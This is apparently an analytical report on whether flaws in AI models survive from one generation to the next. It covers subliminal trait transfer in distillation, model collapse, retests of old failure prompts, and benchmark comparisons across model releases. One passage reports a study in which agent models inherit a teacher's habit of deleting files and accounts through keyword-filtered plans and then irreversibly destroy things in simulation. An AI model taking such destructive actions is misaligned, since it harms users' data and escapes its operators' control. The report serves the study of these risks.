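The evidence is mixed on whether teacher and student must share a base model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and OLMo students on numbers from Qwen teachers, to test whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers would transfer. The largest rise in any of the six combinations was 1.3 percentage points, for OLMo students and dogs, and the researchers concluded that no transfer occurred. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer between different models but describes it as substantially weaker than transfer within one model.

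Tang and colleagues looked for weak effects more systematically. They used small models whose developers had published enough detail for the researchers to vary one shared property at a time, and trained students under many settings. They then counted the students that were more likely than every control to name the teacher's favourite animal. The last column gives the median rise in the probability of naming that animal among those students only.

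| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

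Only a small fraction of the students in the last row beat every control, but that was still 774 students, and a count above 229 would have been unlikely if the teacher's preference made no difference. So none of the shared properties is strictly necessary for the effect, though sharing all of them makes it much larger. Other groups may have found no effect because their tests were too small to detect a rise of two or three points.

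These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary distillation. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The experiment also tests only a small change in architecture, because Pythia and OLMo are both transformers with similar tokenizers. It leaves open whether a state-space student would learn a preference from numbers generated by a transformer.

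The data that developers reuse often carries much more meaning than numbers, which carry almost none. Tang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested a setup closer to commercial use. The researchers trained a teacher model to delete files and accounts when milder actions were available. The teacher then wrote plans for 400 harmless tasks, such as listing directories, and the researchers threw out every plan that contained a word like "delete", "remove" or "wipe". They trained student models on the remaining plans, then gave them ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

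When teacher and student were both Llama-3.1-8B, the student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulated system where the actions took effect, 33.9% of the student's attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original's. The average rate of destructive choices also rose when a Llama teacher trained a Qwen student. So a customer could inherit a dangerous habit from another company's model, despite a careful keyword filter.

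The size of the effect is uncertain, since three training runs of the 8-billion-parameter student gave rates from 8.8% to 59.8%. The filter may also have contributed to the problem, because it kept as few as 64 of the 400 plans, and these could have been unusual. Some of the increase came from distillation in general, because students of a harmless teacher also became more destructive when they had to act without investigating first. That part disappeared once the students could look up information, but the part due to the teacher's bias remained.

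Developers can try to block this transfer during training. Liu and colleagues measured a direction inside the student that corresponded to the unwanted trait and penalised training steps that moved too far along it. Harmful answers fell from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. But they had to know which trait to look for, and a developer often won't know which flaws the older model has.

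### When an older model does the grading

Distillation doesn't require the older model to write anything. Tang and colleagues also tested a method in which the student continues a passage from a public collection, and the teacher gives its own probability for every possible next token at each position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The researchers first gave the teacher a preference for bears by training it on invented documents, and screened the student's text for any mention of bears.

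The preference passed to the student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from successive generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In 13 of the 30, the student picked up more of the preference from the different model than from a teacher built on its own base model. Changing the base model therefore protects the student much less here than it does when the student learns from numbers.

This probably happens because the teacher assigns the word "bear" a probability even where the text doesn't mention bears, and the student learns to match it. Filtering the text was not enough to prevent this, but the researchers removed most of the transfer by excluding the names of ten animals when comparing the two models' probabilities. They did this in a version of the method that used only the teacher's most likely tokens. Almost no transfer remained when a 160-million-parameter Pythia model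 taught a 410-million-parameter one. A developer could also exclude the words involved in a verbal habit like the goblins, but harmful advice has no short list of words to exclude.

DeepSeek trained V4 to match several specialist models, so transfer from teacher to student could matter in commercial training. But Tang and colleagues did most of their detailed work on models of 160 million parameters and tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours. Their results show that a student can inherit its teacher's preferences, but not how much a large commercial model would inherit.

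A grader that gives one score per answer passes on less information than a teacher that supplies thousands of probabilities, though the goblin case suggests that scores alone can pass on a flaw. OpenAI doesn't say whether people or a model produced the scores, but the effect on training would be the same. If a developer keeps one grading model through three generations, its biases can shape all three, whatever their architecture. Replacing the grader could remove the cause of the flaw without changing the network, but the flaw may already be in answers the developer has saved for fine-tuning.

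### Model-written text on the web

Text from older models also reaches new ones when developers collect web pages. The best-studied result is model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety as each generation trains on more text from earlier ones. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe each training set as a mixture of model-written and human text. As the model-written share rises, common patterns take up more of the data and rare ones disappear.

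Suppose a fact appears once in 10,000 training examples, and the next model trains only on 10,000 examples written by the first. Even if every model reproduces exactly the proportions it saw, the fact has a 37% chance of being absent from the second training set. After five such rounds, this chance rises to about 73%. Once the fact is gone, later models can't recover it from their predecessors' text, so they must guess or abstain when asked about it.

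Real training sets still contain a lot of human text, which makes this outcome much less likely. Xie and Hu report that model-written text does less damage when it is added to human text than when it replaces that text. They also describe collapse as generally irreversible. That may be true of a collapsed model, but a developer who has kept the older data can train a new model on it.

Unlike subliminal learning, model collapse builds up over many generations and doesn't need a teacher with an unusual trait. The subliminal learning experiments mostly cover a single step from teacher to student, and Xie and Hu say it is an open question whether a trait would survive several steps. If each step passed on half of a habit, about 3% would remain after five steps. But a reward that strengthened the habit at every step, as OpenAI's apparently did, could keep it going indefinitely.

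A new architecture offers little protection against collapse, because rare examples disappear from the data before any network is trained on it. Xie and Hu review cases in both diffusion image generators and language models. Developers can address the loss more directly by choosing what data to collect, as DeepSeek did when it removed machine-generated pages from V4's corpus.

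## Old failures tried again on newer models

The simplest way to find out whether a flaw has survived is to try the prompt that exposed it on the next model. Anyone with access to the model can do this in minutes, and both critics and defenders of language models have done it since 2020. Old failures usually disappear, but this is weaker evidence for the turnover view than it looks, because each prompt tests only one instance of a flaw. It is harder to tell whether the whole class of failures has disappeared too.

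### Marcus's prompts for GPT-2 and GPT-3

In January 2020, Gary Marcus published a list of easy prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had failed. GPT-2 could only continue a text, so Marcus wrote "I have four plates and put one cookie on each" and left the total blank. The model filled in "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". He took such errors as a sign that researchers should invest in other approaches. Later that year, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a similar case against the next model in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020). When they described a thirsty person with a cold who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

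In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried nine of the GPT-2 prompts and six of the GPT-3 prompts on a more advanced version of GPT-3. In *My Bet* (2022), he counted five to seven of the nine answers as correct, depending on strictness, and 4.5 of the six. Alexander concluded that each failure Marcus finds "gets corrected within a year or two", though by his count at least 3.5 of the 15 answers were still wrong. A tester who tried all 15 prompts on GPT-4 in 2023 judged every answer correct, so the last of these failures disappeared within about three years.

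Some of these failures may have come from the wording of the prompts. Given "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", the newer GPT-3 continued with "Spanish". Alexander thought this reasonable, because Americans writing in English rarely mention being fluent in English. When he wrote "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely" instead, the same model answered "English". The forum post *Is GPT 3 capable of reasoning* describes an earlier test that told GPT-3 it was the physicist Stephen Hawking answering questions, and reports that it handled every example well. If that report is right, a two-sentence introduction prevented failures that Alexander still found in a later version without one. The GPT-4 test also began with an instruction, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new model.

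Marcus replied to Alexander's post a day later in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that models had become more likely to get any given example right, but argued that what matters is "the replicability of the general phenomena", such as failures of physical or social reasoning and losing track of objects. He saw no sign that any model had overcome these. Davis had just asked GPT-3 when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again, and the answer was nine months. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many such failures in GPT-4 within a day, but Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

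The two men largely agreed about what the next model would do. They disagreed about whether a steady decline in particular errors would eventually eliminate the whole class of errors, and a test of 15 prompts could not settle that.

### How the choice of prompts affects the score

Davis pointed out that Alexander had tested only prompts the old model got wrong, so Alexander could not detect any that the newer model answered worse. Testing only past failures can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't changed.

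Suppose a model answers 50 prompts correctly 90% of the time and another 50 correctly 10% of the time. On a first run, it fails about 5 of the easier prompts and 45 of the harder ones. If someone runs those 50 failures again on the same model, it will get about 9 of them right by chance, so 18% of the failures will appear to be fixed. It will also fail about 9 of the prompts it got right the first time, but nobody will notice unless they run those again too.

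An unchanged model with an 18% chance on each prompt would get four or more of Alexander's six right only about 1% of the time. The improvement was therefore probably real, but six prompts are too few to measure it. Marcus and Davis published a larger set of 157 GPT-3 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) counts 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among them. Marcus reports that the improvement was far more modest when Davis tried the full set on the 2022 model. The model gave fewer absurd answers and no longer made some of the old errors, but it got some questions wrong that GPT-3 had got right.

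The critics' choice of prompts biases the count in the other direction. Marcus and Davis designed their 2020 prompts to be difficult and dropped those that AI Dungeon, a game running on a version of GPT-3, had answered sensibly, without recording how many they dropped. Davis described a later set, *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one story. The failure rate in these collections is therefore weak evidence of how often the models fail in ordinary use.

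A critic can also produce six new failures for almost any model. If the old model failed on half of all questions and the new one fails on one in a hundred, the critic can still compile an equally long list by searching longer. Retesting old prompts therefore makes model turnover look more effective than it is, while a collection of new failures makes it look useless. For a fair comparison, both sides would need to agree on a rule for producing prompts before anyone sees the results.

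### The bet on image generators

Alexander's other test came closer to this, because he and his opponent fixed the prompts and the pass mark in advance. In 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw all the things a prompt mentioned but often combined them wrongly. Alexander guessed that "a few months of future research" would solve the problem. A reader called Vitor replied that solving it would take something close to human-level intelligence, and they bet $100 on the outcome.

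*Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, Alexander's account from 2025, gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the bettors would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten images for each. One prompt asked for an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick, and another for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern would judge any disagreement. Robots could replace the people in the prompts because some generators refused to draw people.

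| Date | Image generator | Prompts passed, of 5 | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

Alexander scored the September 2022 images himself and gave them a 3, which he announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge asked his professional labellers to check. They passed only the cat in a top hat. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, for example, and the red basketball was orange. Since Alexander was more generous than the outside graders the one time both scored the images, his score of 3 for Imagen 3 may also be too high.

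Vitor was wrong about what success would require, but Alexander underestimated how long it would take. Image generators took two and a half to three years to reach the pass mark, instead of a few months, and several new ones failed to reach it. Prediction market users made a similar mistake, giving a 62% chance that Surge would declare a win on images made before the end of 2023. A company that had postponed a repair in 2022 because of Alexander's forecast would have waited far longer than it planned.

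The terms were also lenient. Suppose a generator draws each prompt correctly in one image out of ten. The chance that at least one of ten images is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and the chance of passing at least three prompts out of five is then about 77%, so Alexander could probably have won with such a generator. GPT-4o did much better, drawing all five prompts correctly on the first try. But the earlier scores show only that a generator could sometimes draw the scene, and a customer also needs to know how often. In *Image generation* (2025), Marcus also complains that people can get what they want by adjusting the prompt but can't count on it.

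### Success on published prompts

A day after Alexander announced his win, Marcus agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won, but objected to the wider claim that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and a developer could have specially trained a model on many similar examples.

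Marcus then gave GPT-4o a new prompt asking for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, a man who should have had one arm had two, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

The failure on the stage prompt is weaker evidence of contamination than it appears, because that prompt is much harder than the old ones. The astronaut prompt has three things to combine, whereas the stage prompt has five characters in a set order, most with an unusual feature. The extra difficulty could explain the failure. To separate the two explanations, we need new prompts about as hard as the old ones. Marcus mentions one such prompt, for which GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That is a single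 success, but memorising the five published prompts would not obviously produce it.

Alexander also found that GPT-4o failed when he added more details to the prompt, asking for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected generators to overcome it by drawing in stages and checking each stage against the prompt. On this account, the same kind of failure remains but begins at more complex prompts, which may be good enough for someone who only wants simple illustrations.

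Marcus offered another bet, predicting that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. That date is over a year away, and he set no limit on how complicated the prompts may be. He said it had taken him under an hour to find half a dozen failures that a teenager could recognise. Someone could repeat that search for an hour in December 2027, using only simple prompts, and compare the number of failures.

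### Davis's drawings

Davis's image tests avoid one problem with Alexander's early comparison because Davis reran the old successes as well as the old failures. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, Davis (2024) gave ChatGPT-4o 17 prompts that he and Marcus had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. The prompts described things such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin with strings but no bridge. ChatGPT had three chances at each, and after a wrong picture Davis explained what was wrong. By his count, it failed on 11 of the 17.

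Davis repeated the test in July 2025 and found that only four of the 11 failures were left. None of the six earlier successes had become a failure. The rabbit now had four ears at the first attempt, and the violin had no bridge. Many of the remaining errors were also smaller than before. Both runs used a product called ChatGPT-4o, so a user going by the name would not have expected any change.

The four remaining failures involved an aeroplane with an eagle's wings, a coffee cup full of holes, orange bicycle pedals and a bicycle without wheels. In 2024, ChatGPT kept drawing the wheels on that last one. In 2025 it left them out, and Davis's only remaining complaint was that the chain did not form a proper loop. He added one new prompt, for a bicycle with both pedals showing, and ChatGPT failed that too, first drawing the pedals in positions that would be impossible to pedal, then leaving one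 out.

This is fairly strong evidence that model turnover removes particular errors quickly, since seven of 11 disappeared in eight months. But the prompts were already public, and Davis both chose them and graded the results. When Marcus tried Google's Nano Banana, he changed the details of the four-eared rabbit prompt in case the model had been specially trained on the original. He reported in *What scaling does and doesn’t buy you* (2025) that the model still had trouble with parts and wholes.

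Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists no image test after July 2025, but other people have tried newer generators. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief executive compared the step from gpt-image-1 to ChatGPT Images 2.0 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-5. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked the new generator for a spider without its left front leg. He tries this prompt on every release, and every earlier generator had failed. ChatGPT Images 2.0 left out the wrong leg, and when he asked for a correction, it drew a spider with five legs.

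In *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, Marcus examined a bicycle diagram from a new ChatGPT generator and thought it better than earlier ones, though it labelled the largest rear gear as the brake. He then asked for an unusually tall tandem with a rack and panniers, and found part of the gear mechanism inside the back wheel. He conceded that the average person couldn't draw this either. His test had moved from counting a rabbit's ears to checking the details of a tandem, which suggests real progress but makes the results hard to compare. Labelling errors seem more persistent. Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) reports that labelling was still going badly wrong in August and gives the example of a map made with OpenAI tools, but it doesn't identify the model.

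Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, argue that scaling up present systems cannot solve the general problem. They name three causes: training data that almost never describe what is absent, attention unsuited to strict logic, and tests that give high scores to pictures that look plausible. Only the second concerns architecture, so if they are right, a new architecture would still leave the other two in place. The violin without a bridge is a small counterexample to the strongest reading of their argument, because it required the generator to leave something out. The spider with the wrong leg missing fits their argument better.

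### The "Alice in Wonderland" problems

A more systematic way to test for a class of flaws is to change details of a problem that should make no difference. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on a question a child could answer. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

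The researchers made four versions of the problem with different small numbers and tried each one at least 30 times on every model. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, but almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. Random variation over GPT-4's 60 trials would typically shift a score by no more than about 6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4 scored 48% and GPT-4o 59%, while many models scored close to zero.

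In control questions, the models could use the same kind of description to say how many girls there were in total. That answer is also M + 1, so they could do the arithmetic and count Alice as a girl. They failed when they also had to answer from her brother's position.

A newer model can pass an old prompt and still have the flaw that the prompt exposed. The researchers released the problem in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The model answered all four versions almost perfectly, and did so again when Bob replaced Alice. But its accuracy collapsed on an unpublished version that mentioned both Alice and Bob.

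Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the published problem had entered the training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples made from the original template. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did badly on the one with both names. Contamination can therefore have this effect, but the experiment doesn't show that it did in Claude. Anthropic would have had only a few weeks to train on the problem, unless similar questions were already in its data.

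The researchers therefore tested reasoning models on other variants, including one about friends instead of siblings. The table gives each model's score on that variant and on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Alice's friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DS-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

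Reasoning helped a great deal. Across three of the newer problems, ordinary models as large as DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 was built, averaged well below 20%. R1's accuracy still varied widely when only the numbers changed. The last row shows a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on another model's written reasoning. It did well on competition problems but got almost every question about Alice's friends wrong, so a customer who chose it for its mathematics score would have had no reason to expect that failure.

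OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini did best, averaging over 70% with only small swings, although the researchers couldn't rule out contamination. The turnover view would predict this result, but the evidence is limited. Nezhurina and colleagues published in January 2026, but the newest of their main models dates from January 2025, and they acknowledge that their problems are not very diverse. Current models could well be free of the flaw, but checking would require unpublished variants of the problems.

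### What o1 kept from next-word prediction

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Thomas McCoy and four colleagues, began with a prediction about the cause of failures, whereas the tests described so far began with failures that somebody had noticed. A model that learns by predicting the next word should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. It should also do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no harder. The researchers found both effects in several language models.

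OpenAI's o1 was a good test of whether the old failures would last, because OpenAI had also trained it to reason through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy and colleagues ran some of the earlier tests on a preview version. One was a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with another a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so that a shift of 13 turns "cat" into "png". The procedure is the same whatever the message, yet o1 correctly decoded 92% of messages made of the most probable text and only 47% of those made of the least probable. It also did better on more probable text when reversing lists of words, swapping words within a sentence and decoding Pig Latin.

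The gap between o1's performance on common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. Earlier models could form an acronym from the first letters of a list of words but did much worse with the second letters. o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Because scores this high could hide a remaining difference, McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It was also better at decoding messages whose letters had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, which is common on the internet, than messages shifted 12 places, except when the message was highly probable.

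Making the test harder after a model passed it was reasonable here, because the researchers were looking for the same difference they had predicted in 2023 and compared tasks of equal difficulty within the same model. A critic who replaces a rabbit with a tandem has no such comparison. The tasks were also less vulnerable to the selection effects in the GPT-3 dispute, because the researchers used a theory to determine which cases should be worse.

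The results support a limited form of the persistence view. New training greatly reduced the errors, but their pattern stayed the same, probably because o1 had also learned by predicting text. McCoy and colleagues suggest that adding a component that doesn't rely on probability, such as one that runs code, might remove the remaining errors. Nobody appears to have published the same tests on a later model, and o1-preview is now two years old, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains.

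Accuracy alone might not reveal an old flaw. On the acronym task, o1 scored almost the same on first and second letters, but it wrote far more hidden reasoning for the second letters. A user would have seen no errors but would have paid for the extra computation.

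## Measurements across generations and across developers

Rerunning a few old prompts can show that a model has changed, but measuring how far a flaw has declined requires giving successive models the same large test under the same conditions. Published scores often don't meet that standard. OpenAI issues a system card with each major model that includes the results of its safety tests. In its safety report on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and data sets change over time. A difference in scores between cards could therefore come from a change in the test rather than in the model.

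### New answers to old requests

The largest improvement comes from a study of ordinary requests. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses 2,000 conversations, each with one request and one answer, from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. They date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. For comparison, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same requests. The share of exchanges containing any kind of failure was 41.7% for the original answers and under 10% for the newer models.

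Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tagged each exchange with signals from a list of 63, such as an unstated assumption by the model. Opus then decided from a summary of the tags whether the exchange had failed. Potts and Sudhof argue that Opus can reliably detect failures in the old answers because it is far more capable than the models that wrote them. It has no such advantage over GPT-5.4 or itself, and when grading it may miss the same mistakes it makes when answering. The new models therefore probably fail more often than measured, though only a very lenient grader could account for the whole drop.

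Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible when the user gives no sign that anything went wrong. In a larger sample of 100,000 WildChat conversations, 79% of failures were invisible, and they report that the vast majority of the new models' failures are invisible too. The second finding is weaker than it sounds, because a conversation with one request and one answer ends before the user can complain, so almost any failure in it counts as invisible. Among WildChat conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible, so a company that relied on complaints would still miss many of them.

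The tags show which problems went away. This table counts exchanges out of 2,000.

| Signal | Original answers | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifts off topic | 74 | 0 |
| Conversation stalls | 167 | 8 |
| Answers without asking for clarification | 790 | 434 |
| Makes a silent assumption | 316 | 199 |
| Delivers more than the user asked for | 344 | 558 |
| Malfunctions | 30 | 69 |

Drifting and stalling almost disappeared, and guessing what the user meant became less common but remained frequent. Excess material and malfunctions got worse. Potts and Sudhof link the excess material to the growing length of models' answers, which seems plausible. They suggest that malfunctions rose because people now expect more of AI, but that can't be right here, since both sets of answers responded to the same requests.

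The most common types of failure also stayed the same: users leaving abruptly, answers to a slightly different question from the one the user meant, and confident errors that the user accepted. A company that built a monitor for these in 2024 could still use it, though it would go off much less often.

### Errors that retreat into narrower subjects

A fixed set of requests becomes less informative as models improve, because fewer requests cause failures. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for each model's weak points. It starts with questions from existing benchmarks, and a language model writes new ones, using web searches and Python to check the answers. Some new questions explore different subjects, while others vary a question that the tested model has already got wrong. The program has 100 attempts per benchmark and favours lines of questioning that have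 produced many errors, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.

The program then sorts the errors into clusters by both the question and how the answer was wrong. Each cluster may be what this report calls a class of flaw. Huang and colleagues used this method to compare four OpenAI models, starting from four benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding), MBPP (short Python programs) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions).

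| Model | MMLU | SuperGLUE | MBPP | TruthfulQA | Average error rate | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 76% | 78% | 80% | 67% | 75% | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | 71% | 57% | 65% | 57% | 63% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31% | 42% | 22% | 47% | 36% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 27% | 21% | 25% | 41% | 29% | 5 |

To separate passing weaknesses from lasting ones, the researchers linked similar clusters in successive models. They counted a cluster as a lasting weakness if it was linked to one in a later model, and as a passing weakness otherwise. Lasting weaknesses often changed form between models. The new clusters in advanced models tended to concern very narrow subjects. One of GPT-5.2's was about hyperfine splitting in electron spectroscopy, which few users will ever ask about.

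These results favour the turnover view, at least for OpenAI. The results for Mistral's small models are more mixed. Between September 2023 and December 2025, their average error rate fell from 81% to 57%, but the number of clusters, or kinds of error, went from 16 to 20, then 19, and back to 16. Huang and colleagues describe the two families as following a similar trend, but this is true only of the error rates.

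Cluster counts are also rather unstable. In another experiment on the same four benchmarks, GPT-5.2 had ten clusters whether Claude 4.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions, twice as many as in the table. Its error rate with Llama's questions was 46%. The program writes different questions for each model, so none of these rates comes from a fixed test or measures how often a model fails in normal use. Human reviewers also found that about 6% of the program's reference answers were wrong. That hardly matters when a model fails on 75% of questions, but a search for failures could collect questions with wrong reference answers, and these might make up a noticeable part of GPT-5.2's 29%.

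### Scores that fall after an upgrade

Both of those studies found clear overall improvement, but Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, found much less on a set of tests that buyers use to judge whether a model is trustworthy. They tested three successive generations from each of four open-weight series, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. None of the 12 models had more than 12 billion parameters. Each model answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, with three wordings of the instructions. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, two tests of social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), a test of recognising toxic statements (ToxiGen), and XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

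The study's main metric, the average size of the change in a score from one generation to the next in either direction, was 8.0 percentage points. In a simulation of models whose true ability never changed, chance alone produced an average change of 2.2 points. The comparison is approximate because the simulation treats answers as independent, but real changes clearly account for most of the 8 points.

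The score fell in 19 of the 40 steps from one generation to the next. The next table gives the total change over two replacements, in percentage points.

| Series | TruthfulQA | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | ToxiGen | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi (6 to 9 billion parameters) | +9.0 | +22.7 | −4.6 | +22.5 | +23.1 |
| Gemma (7 to 12 billion) | −15.1 | +33.3 | +2.0 | +7.1 | +12.8 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | −0.8 | +11.6 | +2.8 | +1.3 | −2.9 |
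| Qwen (7 billion) | −17.8 | +2.3 | +4.0 | −9.6 | −10.5 |

Eight of ten scores rose in the two series whose models grew, compared with only five of ten in the two whose models stayed the same size. Four series are too few to show that size made the difference, but a newer model of the same size won't necessarily be more trustworthy than the small one it replaces.

The test may have caused some of the falls in score. One of the three instructions asked models to reason before answering, but the researchers cut every reply off after 64 tokens and took the last option letter it contained. A newer model that reasons at greater length could lose points without becoming less truthful. This might help explain why Qwen fell by 26.6 points on TruthfulQA from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. Without that drop, the average change in TruthfulQA scores would be slightly positive instead of a fall of 3.1 points. The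 researchers also compressed the models to save memory and used non-standard versions of four of the benchmarks. They limit their conclusion to small open-weight models under these conditions, and advise retesting every materially new release instead of relying on an old score.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes models less accurate by splitting complete task instructions into pieces. One task is to calculate how much profit Josh made by buying a house for $80,000, spending $50,000 on repairs and selling it. In the split version, a simulated user first says that Josh has sold his home and asks for the profit, then gives the purchase price, the repair cost and the rise in value in separate messages.

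The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six kinds of task: Python code, database queries, calls to other software, school mathematics, table captions, and summaries. They ran each task ten times in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance was 39% lower with split instructions than with complete ones. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

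Because the researchers repeated each task, they could separate ability from consistency. They define aptitude as the score a model reaches in the best tenth of its runs on a task, and unreliability as the gap between that score and the one that marks the worst tenth. With complete instructions, GPT-4.1 had an aptitude of 82 and a low score of 68, so its unreliability was 14 points. With split instructions, its aptitude fell to 71 and its low score to 24, which raised its unreliability to 47 points. The model could still do most of the tasks, but its success on any given attempt depended largely on chance. Across all 15 models, aptitude fell by about 16% and unreliability more than doubled.

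Laban and colleagues trace this to models that attempt a full answer too early, guess missing details and then stick to those guesses. Potts and Sudhof's tags for missing clarification and silent assumptions describe much the same behaviour. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their longer answers left more room for assumptions. Repeating all the earlier instructions in every message recovered only part of the loss.

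The researchers have since tested models from GPT-5 onwards on the same six tasks. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The real improvement could be as small as three percentage points, because the two figures use different baselines. The original 39% compares split instructions with the complete original ones, while the newer figure, as The Decoder describes it, compares them with all the pieces in a single message. Measured that way, the original loss would have been about 36%.

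This is the best evidence here for the persistence view, because the flaw affected every model from eight developers and then remained through at least one major generation change. But the simulated user never notices a mistake or loses patience, and all the tasks have checkable answers. The researchers expect real conversations to go worse. Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* (2026) makes the code available, so anyone can run the test on a newer model.

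### Accuracy and willingness to answer

Hallucination rates are harder to compare across generations because a model can give fewer false answers by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5-thinking-mini four months later. The last two rows below are calculated from the first three.

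| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstains | 1% | 52% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it answers | 76% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it doesn't get right | 99% | 33% |

The newer model is slightly less accurate, but the older one gives nearly three times as many false answers. A user who trusts whatever the model says would see a smaller improvement, because more than half of the answers the newer model does give are still wrong. All three error rates in the table could reasonably be called the "hallucination rate", so two reports on the same pair of models could disagree about the size of the improvement and both be correct.

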